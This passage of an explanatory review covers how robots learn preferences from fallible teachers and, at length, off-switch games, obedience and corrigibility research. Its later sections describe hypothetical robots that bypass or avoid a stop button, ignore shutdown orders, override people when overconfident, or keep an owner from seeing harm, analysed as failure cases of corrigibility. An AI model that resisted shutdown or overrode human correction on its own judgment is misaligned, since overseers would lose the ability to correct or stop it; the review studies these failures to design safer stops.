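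- a set of arms, each of which produces items with fixed probabilities that the learner doesn't know;
- a rationality parameter β for each teacher;
- a cost for asking each teacher;
- a query profile, which gives the probability that a question will be about any particular pair of items;
- a discount factor γ, as in the assistance game.

At each step, the learner either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives the item's utility without seeing how much it was. If it asks, it takes a penalty that depends on the teacher, and the teacher says which of two items they prefer. A household robot is often in the same position, because it can see where it put a mug but not how satisfied the owner is.

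In Freedman and colleagues' example, a program recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to her, papers on benchmarks 5 and theory papers 1.

| Conference | Applications | Benchmarks | Theory | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

ICLR is the best choice, but if application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, ICLR would average 5.0 and ICML 5.2. The program therefore has to learn both whether application papers are better than benchmark papers and by how much.

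The robot can ask three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Professor 1 answers at random, so the robot learns nothing from asking. Professor 3 practically always prefers application papers, whether they are worth 8 or 6, so her answers show which papers are better but not by how much. Professor 2 prefers application papers 50.75% of the time if they are worth 8 and 50.25% if they are worth 6. How often he makes mistakes depends on the size of the gap, so he can sometimes be more informative than Professor 3.

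The program would need over 100,000 of his answers to tell those two percentages apart with 95% reliability. With a teacher whose β is 1, about 30 answers would be enough, because she would prefer application papers 95% of the time in one case and 73% in the other.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues had already studied this effect in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), using 21 simulated teachers with β values from 0 to 4. At each step, their program chose the teacher whose next answer should improve its estimate most. It began with the most rational teachers, whose answers quickly showed which restaurants were better, and then moved to less rational ones, whose mistakes showed how much better those restaurants were. After 100 questions, its estimates were more accurate than those of a program that always asked the most rational teacher.

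This works only if mistakes become more common as the gap narrows, as the Boltzmann model assumes. Suppose lapses of attention make a teacher pick the worse paper 5% of the time, whatever the gap. A program that assumes she is a Boltzmann teacher with β = 1 will infer a gap of about 2.9, and if the true gap is 1, it will recommend the wrong conference. For the mug, where only the order matters, it is always better to ask the more accurate person if both cost the same.

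### Planning when to ask

Freedman and colleagues turn the HUB into a POMDP with a hidden state that never changes, made up of the utilities and the arms' probabilities. Their method, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), solves it approximately. It draws possible states from the learner's belief, simulates sequences of pulls and questions in each, and picks the action with the best average result. To estimate rewards beyond the end of a simulated sequence, it assumes that the learner will keep pulling whichever arm then looks best. ATS can therefore compare the benefit of a question with the reward the learner gives up by asking it, which Barnett and colleagues' program didn't have to do.

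They tested ATS on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. The baselines mixed random pulls and questions for 50, 100 or 200 steps, then settled on the conference that looked best. ATS earned more discounted reward than any of them and estimated the utilities more accurately. The baselines that explored for 100 or 200 steps found the best conference about as often as ATS, but lost reward while they explored.

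This comparison gives ATS an advantage, because the baselines could learn only from Professor 2, whose answers are almost random. A more convincing test compared ATS with a version that decided when to ask but got a random professor each time. That version earned less and typically failed to identify the best conference. Choosing the teacher helped here, though one of the three professors was designed to be useless.

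In a second application, the "teachers" were three COVID-19 tests of different accuracy and price, and the arms were two vaccines and no vaccine. ATS identified the better vaccine, but a baseline that chose at random among the three arms and never paid for a test earned slightly more on average. Even correct information can cost more than it earns back in the time available.

Freedman and colleagues also give bounds on the number of questions. If p is the accuracy of the worst teacher on the hardest pair, r is the number of correct answers needed and κ is the required confidence, their upper bound is

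r(1 − p) / (pκ).

The formula correctly implies that less accurate teachers must answer more questions, but it can't be used as a practical guide. With p = 0.9 and r = 100, it gives 22 questions at 50% confidence and 12 at 95%. More confidence should require more questions, and getting 100 correct answers would take about 111 questions on average. The lower bound, for getting at least one correct answer about every pair, is negative when κ is greater than p, so it is no use when the robot needs more confidence than a single answer can provide.

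### Estimating β, and what the model leaves out

The planner needs a value of β for each teacher. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it by asking everyone to compare the same two items. If a person picks the worse item with probability P, then

β × gap = ln(1/P − 1).

A person who gets the mug wrong 10% of the time scores ln 9, or 2.20. The gap between the places is 20, so β is 2.20/20, or 0.11, as in the first section. Someone who gets it wrong 30% of the time scores 0.85. Even if the robot doesn't know the gap, it can tell that the first person's β is 2.6 times the second's. In 100 simulations with β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. The robot can still tell the two teachers apart, but the error is much too large for it to measure the smaller β.

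The formula assumes that the robot knows which item is worse. A HUB also assumes that every β is zero or more, so it cannot represent liars. The robot could identify them only by using judgements that somebody it trusts has verified.

All the teachers in a HUB also share one utility function. If Ana wants the mug in the dishwasher and Ben wants it in the cupboard, the robot will treat one of them as a poor judge of the other's preference and consult that person less. Freedman and colleagues leave combining different values to social choice theory. They warn that biased estimates of β could lead a system to ask some groups of people less often and miss their views.

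The HUB doesn't include locations and assumes that teachers always answer. The HOP-POMDP includes locations and the chance that a person won't answer, but its robot asks only about its own location. A household robot would need to combine the two models. It would also need Nanavati and colleagues' model of willingness, since the most informative teacher may be tired of being asked.

### Many robots and few supervisors

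A company with a fleet of delivery robots has the opposite problem, because many robots share a few people. Suppose each robot needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others, and one person supervises them all. Two or more robots will need help at the same moment 9% of the time in a fleet of ten, and 60% of the time in a fleet of forty. Whether the supervisor is free to help one robot therefore depends on whether the others need help.

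*Scaled Autonomy* (2020) learns from a supervisor's choices which robot to help first. With only a few robots, a person can watch them all and take over the one that most needs help. The method fits a score to each robot's situation by treating these takeovers as Boltzmann choices, in which robots with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. In a larger fleet, it gives the supervisor control of the robot with the highest score. The weakness is that if the supervisor regularly misses one kind of failure in the small fleet, the method will learn to give that failure a low score in the large one.

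*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) instead ranks robots by a priority that the designers choose. For example, robots that have broken a safety constraint can come before those that are only uncertain. The robots also learn from each takeover, so they should need fewer later on. The study measures the return on human effort, which is the fleet's reward relative to the amount of help people gave. In simulations with 100 robots, this return depended heavily on how the program allocated supervisors.

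The order in which robots get help matters for the same reason as the threshold for asking: some mistakes do more harm than others. If the program ranks robots by uncertainty alone, one that can't decide between two dishwasher racks gets help before one that is 95% sure the pan it is about to hand someone is cool, even though a hot pan could burn that person.

### What the helper already knows

An available, willing and careful helper can still fail if they don't understand the request. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested this with an online game in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*. Some participants wrote help requests on a robot's behalf, and others tried to carry them out by steering the robot, connecting two of its parts, fetching an object, or finding a room and making a repair there. The experimenters gave only some helpers extra information, such as labels on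 the parts. Both groups of helpers received the same requests, and neither could ask questions.

On the 321 requests given to both groups, informed helpers succeeded 77% of the time and uninformed helpers 60%. The gap was still statistically significant after Ekpo and colleagues accounted for the same people writing or acting on several requests. But a simpler comparison of each helper's overall success rate found no significant difference (p = 0.076), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

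At these rates, if an informed colleague is in her office less than 78% of the time, the robot is more likely to get the job done by asking an uninformed person standing beside it. At 78%, the two choices are about equally likely to work, since the colleague's 77% success rate when she is in becomes 60% overall (0.78 × 77%), the same as the uninformed person's.

The robot can also change the request. In the repair task, the parts had invented names such as "Vornak" and "Torvin", which the uninformed helpers couldn't look up. They did better when a request also described the parts' colour or shape. In the fetching task, the uninformed helpers could make up for some of the missing information by exploring the building. If the robot can add only one more detail, it should therefore choose something the helper can't find out by looking around.

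Ekpo and colleagues also had three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 24 requests, which they tested on 70 people. Informed helpers succeeded 74% of the time and uninformed ones 58%, a gap about as large as before. Uninformed helpers did better with the models' requests than with human ones in all four tasks, but the results came from separate studies with different participants, so the wording may not be the reason. The models wrote each request for all helpers, so the study did not test whether they could close the gap if they knew who would be reading.

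## When may a robot disregard an order or a stop?

After a helper answers its question, a robot is still free to choose what to do next, but people who give an order or press the stop button expect to make that choice themselves. A robot sometimes needs to disobey, because the speaker may be careless, mistaken or malicious. But a robot that can reject a bad order can also reject a justified correction, because in both cases a person contradicts the robot's estimate and the robot has only its own model for judging who is right.

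### A switch that the robot can bypass

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to two moves. The robot moves first, and can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the person, such as disabling the switch. If the robot waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot and the person both get the plan's reward if it is carried out and 0 if it isn't. The game is a small assistance game, so only the person knows the reward.

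A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing from waiting, and a mistaken stop would keep it from putting the mug away. An uncertain robot can benefit from being stopped. Suppose it plans to use the dishwasher and believes this has a 0.7 chance of being right. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she stops the plan only when it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad. This benefit requires stops that depend on the reward. A faulty fuse that halted half of all plans at random would reduce their value from 4 to 2.

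Now suppose the person errs with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

Once e passes 0.3, this falls below 4 and, under the model, the robot should stop deferring. If the robot's confidence in its plan is p, and p is above one half, it should defer only while e is less than 1 − p, that is, only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it thinks it is. At p = 0.99, that excludes anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. The rule is the same whether or not the robot's confidence is justified.

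Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) show in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that whether a robot should wait for a person's judgment depends on five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, its average gain if good, its average loss if bad, and how often the person judges correctly in each case. Suppose the possible gain adds 7 to the plan's expected value and the possible loss subtracts 3, so acting without waiting is worth 4. Waiting is worth 5.5 if the person never stops a good plan but misses half the bad ones. If she instead catches every bad plan but also stops half the good ones, waiting is worth only 3.5, and the robot would do better to act without her.

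Under the Boltzmann model, the person who chose correctly nine times in ten between +10 and −10 has a β of 0.11. When she chooses between +10 and 0, the gap is half as large and she errs 25% of the time, so waiting for her is worth only 4.5. The model predicts fewer errors at higher stakes, so a robot can trust an emergency stop more than a stop over a mug. But some people judge badly even when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

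They also work out the case in which the robot's belief about the plan's reward is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ²s − |μ|c,

where s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving a plan rises with its reward, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. More doubt makes the robot more willing to wait, but designers can't simply make it doubt everything. The game's value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the true uncertainty, and excess doubt did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

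### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

Even a faultless person may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

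| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can judge only by the version. She stops the code on version 1.0, where its average reward is −1, and allows it on version 2.0, where its average reward is +2, so the expected reward is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the expected reward rises to 1.75. The best joint plan includes bypassing her, even though she makes no mistakes and both want the same thing.

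If the assistant could tell her everything it had observed, it could safely leave every decision to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, sometimes makes the assistant defer less under the best plan. A household robot that reports "mug is clean" but not "mug is cracked" might therefore ask less often than one that reports nothing.

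### Orders from a fallible owner

People rarely stop a robot and mostly tell it what to do. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's reward function from her orders and then does what seems best. They call the difference in expected reward between the two the autonomy advantage.

Suppose an owner wants every mug in the dishwasher but gives the wrong order one time in ten, and a robot gains 10 points for each mug it handles correctly and loses 10 for each it doesn't. A robot that always obeys averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points per mug. A robot that learns from her orders what she wants eventually scores 10, an advantage of 2. Milli and colleagues prove that a learning robot with a correct model, choosing the best action for its average belief about what the person wants, never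 does worse on average than an obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. When the person errs more often, the eventual advantage is larger but takes the robot longer to reach.

A robot with a wrong model can do worse by disobeying than by obeying. Suppose one mug in five has a gold rim and belongs in the cupboard, but the robot's model has no feature for rims. The robot mistakes her "cupboard" orders for slips and puts every mug in the dishwasher, earning 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Obeying would still have earned 8, so the robot now does 2 worse by disobeying instead of 2 better.

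In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more than necessary but eventually reached the full advantage, so designers should include too many features rather than too few. A wrong estimate of β did not harm a robot that picked the reward function that best fitted the orders, because changing β rescales all the rewards without changing their ranking. A wrong estimate could, however, mislead a robot that also used prior beliefs.

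Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first orders (ten in their simulation). For each one, it fits a reward function to that order alone and checks whether the function would have led it to the same action. If too many orders fail this check, no setting of the robot's weights explains the orders, and the robot continues to obey. In the simulation, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

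For example, suppose a cupboard has three shelves and height is the robot's only feature, with a single weight. Either higher or lower is better, so the middle shelf can never be best. If an owner wants the mug there, beside the others, her order fails the test and the robot keeps obeying her. But the test would not detect that the gold rims matter, because the orders "cupboard" and "dishwasher" each make sense alone. They show that something is missing only when taken together.

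### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looks at what happens when the error is in the robot's code. (CIRL is the original name of the assistance game.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action earns either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

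The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but it rates the risky action higher for both values, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which loses 50 points and lowers the average by 2.5. Since nothing earns more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a stop button doesn't help, because the robot treats a stop as further evidence about θ and carries on.

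If the programmers hard-code the robot to halt when someone tells it to, the person can order the safe action and then a stop. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The average stays there only until the robot finds a route that avoids the places where the stop button works. The faulty robot expects to gain by taking that route, and the average turns negative again.

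Carey tries two fixes. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but the robot then shuts down even when it is working properly, so it achieves nothing. The second is meant to make the robot indifferent to the button by giving it whatever reward it would have expected to earn from that point on. This works if avoiding the button is slightly worse for the robot than passing it, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

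The test by Milli and colleagues can also fail. Suppose the robot's software records placing a mug gently and dropping it as the same action, "put down". The robot predicts every order and passes the test, but it still drops the mugs.

Carey concludes that a stop should depend on as little of the system as possible. He wants a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the robot. He also wants the robot to have no incentive to damage or avoid the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the robot's reward function is wrong. He thinks such a system is possible within an assistance game but doesn't construct one.

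### What defenders of the theory reply

Some defenders answer that Carey's cases fall outside the theory's claims. In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Adam Gleave says that, to his knowledge, the original researchers never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. He adds that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool and said that current inference methods cannot track the kinds of uncertainty that truly advanced systems would need.

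In the same discussion, Rohin Shah mentions the usual defences against a wrong model, such as letting the robot consider many models at once. This would help if one of them had the correct sign. Carey had already objected that reasoning over every possible world and reward function is intractable, so the robot's models will always leave out some errors. That objection seems right for a stop button, which people need most when the rest of the system has failed.

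Freedman and Gleave also show that a robot can have reason to ignore a shutdown order even if it has no bugs. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but shutting down would forfeit 99 rounds in which it might discover the second. Its best policy is therefore to stay on and propose something else. Giving the person a third reply, "wait", fixes the problem in this case. She can then reject one action without shutting the robot down, so it has no reason to ignore her when she does say "shut down".

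Freedman and Gleave's other two cases involve people who make mistakes and questions that take up people's time. They accept that a useful robot will sometimes act without asking, and suggest studying behaviour that is nearly corrigible. A corrigible robot lets people correct it or switch it off.

A robot that defers to people because it is uncertain about their preferences will defer less as it learns, and not at all once it is certain. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses this objection, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised against Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The loss of deference may be harmless if the robot has learned the right preferences, but if it has become sure of the wrong ones, it will dismiss a person's protests as human error.

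### Steering the robot with one move

A person can also lose control because the robot misreads a sensible action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) demonstrates this with a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third and the robot adds the fourth. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

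A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person builds as if she were alone. If she wants both blocks at the side, she must place hers there. If she wants one of each, she could start with either. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely under the first goal, and a robot that began with probability b for that goal raises it to

2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the result is 0.33. The robot still infers that she wants one of each and puts its block on top. If she starts on top instead, it puts its block at the side, so it builds the wrong shape either way. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot get the shape she wants, whatever she does and however rational the robot assumes she is.

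Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution adds two layers of reasoning. The person anticipates how this simple robot would respond, including its occasional mistakes, and the improved robot interprets her action with that in mind. With b at 0.2 and a moderately error-prone simple robot (a β of 1), their formulas give these expected rewards:

| What she wants | She places a block at the side | She places a block on top |
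|---|---|---|
| Both at the side | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| One of each | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Each goal now has its own best action. If she always chooses the better action for her goal, the improved robot can infer with certainty from a block at the side that her goal is "both at the side", whatever it believed before.

The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies for the whole task if every goal has signalling actions that no other goal shares and signalling has no downside for the person. The algorithm checks both conditions, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human and robot actions.

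The proof assumes almost perfectly rational play. With the numbers above, a block at the side raises the robot's belief to 0.71 if the person has a β of 5, but only to 0.31 if her β is 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by computing the two robots' beliefs for this block task over a range of starting beliefs and levels of rationality. They report no tests with people.

The improved robot can do worse than the simple one when people don't signal. Suppose 80% of users want one of each and choose their first block at random. The improved robot misreads half of them and so builds the wrong shape 40% of the time, while the simple robot is wrong 20% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the improved robot still gives people more control because it responds to what they do. But they use "corrigible" to mean that a person can steer the robot to any goal. The game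 has no stop button, and a saboteur could steer the robot as easily as its owner could.

### Three rules for the same stop button

These results suggest that designers might have a robot weight every input by its estimated reliability, always obey a stop but filter what it learns from the stop, or confirm a doubtful order with a second person.

| Rule | If the person is malicious | If the robot is wrong |
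|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything by reliability | Little harm, unless he has a good record | It may override a justified stop |
| Honour every stop, filter the lesson | He can halt the work as often as he likes | It halts, provided the switch works and it hasn't avoided it |
| Confirm with a second person | He causes a delay, or needs an accomplice | Harm may continue while it waits |

The first rule, which follows from the off-switch game, is that a robot may disregard a stop from someone who is more likely to be wrong than it is. Suppose a stranger is normally right nine times in ten, but there is a chance m that he is a saboteur who is always wrong on purpose. His overall error rate is 0.1 + 0.9m, so a robot that is 70% sure of its action stops deferring to him once m exceeds about 22%. An overconfident robot may override people it should obey. The earlier robot, which was 95% sure of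 the dishwasher when it should have been 70% sure, would override a stop from a person who is right 90% of the time. It would expect to gain 3.6 points by carrying on, when it should expect to lose 5.9.

Under the second rule, the household loses an average of 4 points per mug if a saboteur stops every trip with a mug. He can't do more damage than that in this example, because halting is worth 0. The filter has to prevent his stops from teaching the robot something false. Suppose the upper rack is worth 10 and the lower 9, and a child stops one in five trips to the upper rack. A robot that counts stopped trips as failures values the upper rack at 8 and switches to the lower. If it leaves those trips out, its estimate stays at 10.

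Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a more general result from Orseau and Armstrong (2016), which shows that some algorithms can learn the best policy as if nobody had interrupted them, as long as interruptions aren't too frequent. But a robot that learns nothing from being stopped will try to put every gold-rimmed mug in the dishwasher, and its owner will have to stop it every time. It is better for the robot to halt at once and then decide how much to learn from the stop, for example with the per-push confidence estimate described earlier.

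Obeying stops is also not enough if the robot influences whether people ask for them. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) therefore require the robot to ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever letting the robot continue would do harm on average. A robot that obeyed every stop but kept its owner out of the kitchen, where she would have seen it doing harm, would fail this condition.

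The third rule makes sabotage harder, but its value depends on which decision needs two people. Suppose two independent people, each right nine times in ten, watch the robot.

| Who can stop the robot | Expected reward, mug | Expected reward, hot or cool pan |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 6.0 | −45.5 |
| Only both together | 6.4 | −90.0 |
| Either of them | 5.6 | −1.0 |

For the pan, the chances of hot and cool are equal, and handing over a hot one carries a penalty of 1,000, as in the earlier example. Requiring two people to agree before the robot stops prevents needless stops, which matters most for mugs. It also raises the chance of missing a justified stop from 10% to 19%, which is disastrous for pans. When an action is dangerous, one person should be able to stop the robot, and two should have to approve before it goes ahead. Even with both approvals, handing over the pan is slightly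 worse than waiting. These figures come only from arithmetic, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a second human only as a possible extension of their game.

A robot should treat orders and stops differently, because a stop usually loses at most the value of the robot's plan, while an order can make it do anything it is capable of. Where halting is safe, the robot should obey a stop from anyone, through a switch that doesn't depend on its reward function. It should weigh orders by the speaker's reliability and authority, and get a second opinion before carrying out a dangerous one. It can also get a second opinion before resuming after a stop.

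Stopping a robot isn't always safe. A robot that freezes while lifting a patient out of bed may injure her, and a saboteur could block a delivery of urgent medicine by stopping the robot that carries it. Designers can make the stop button trigger a safe end to the lift, such as lowering the patient back onto the bed. A delivery of urgent medicine has no safe way to end early, so someone else must be able to complete it.
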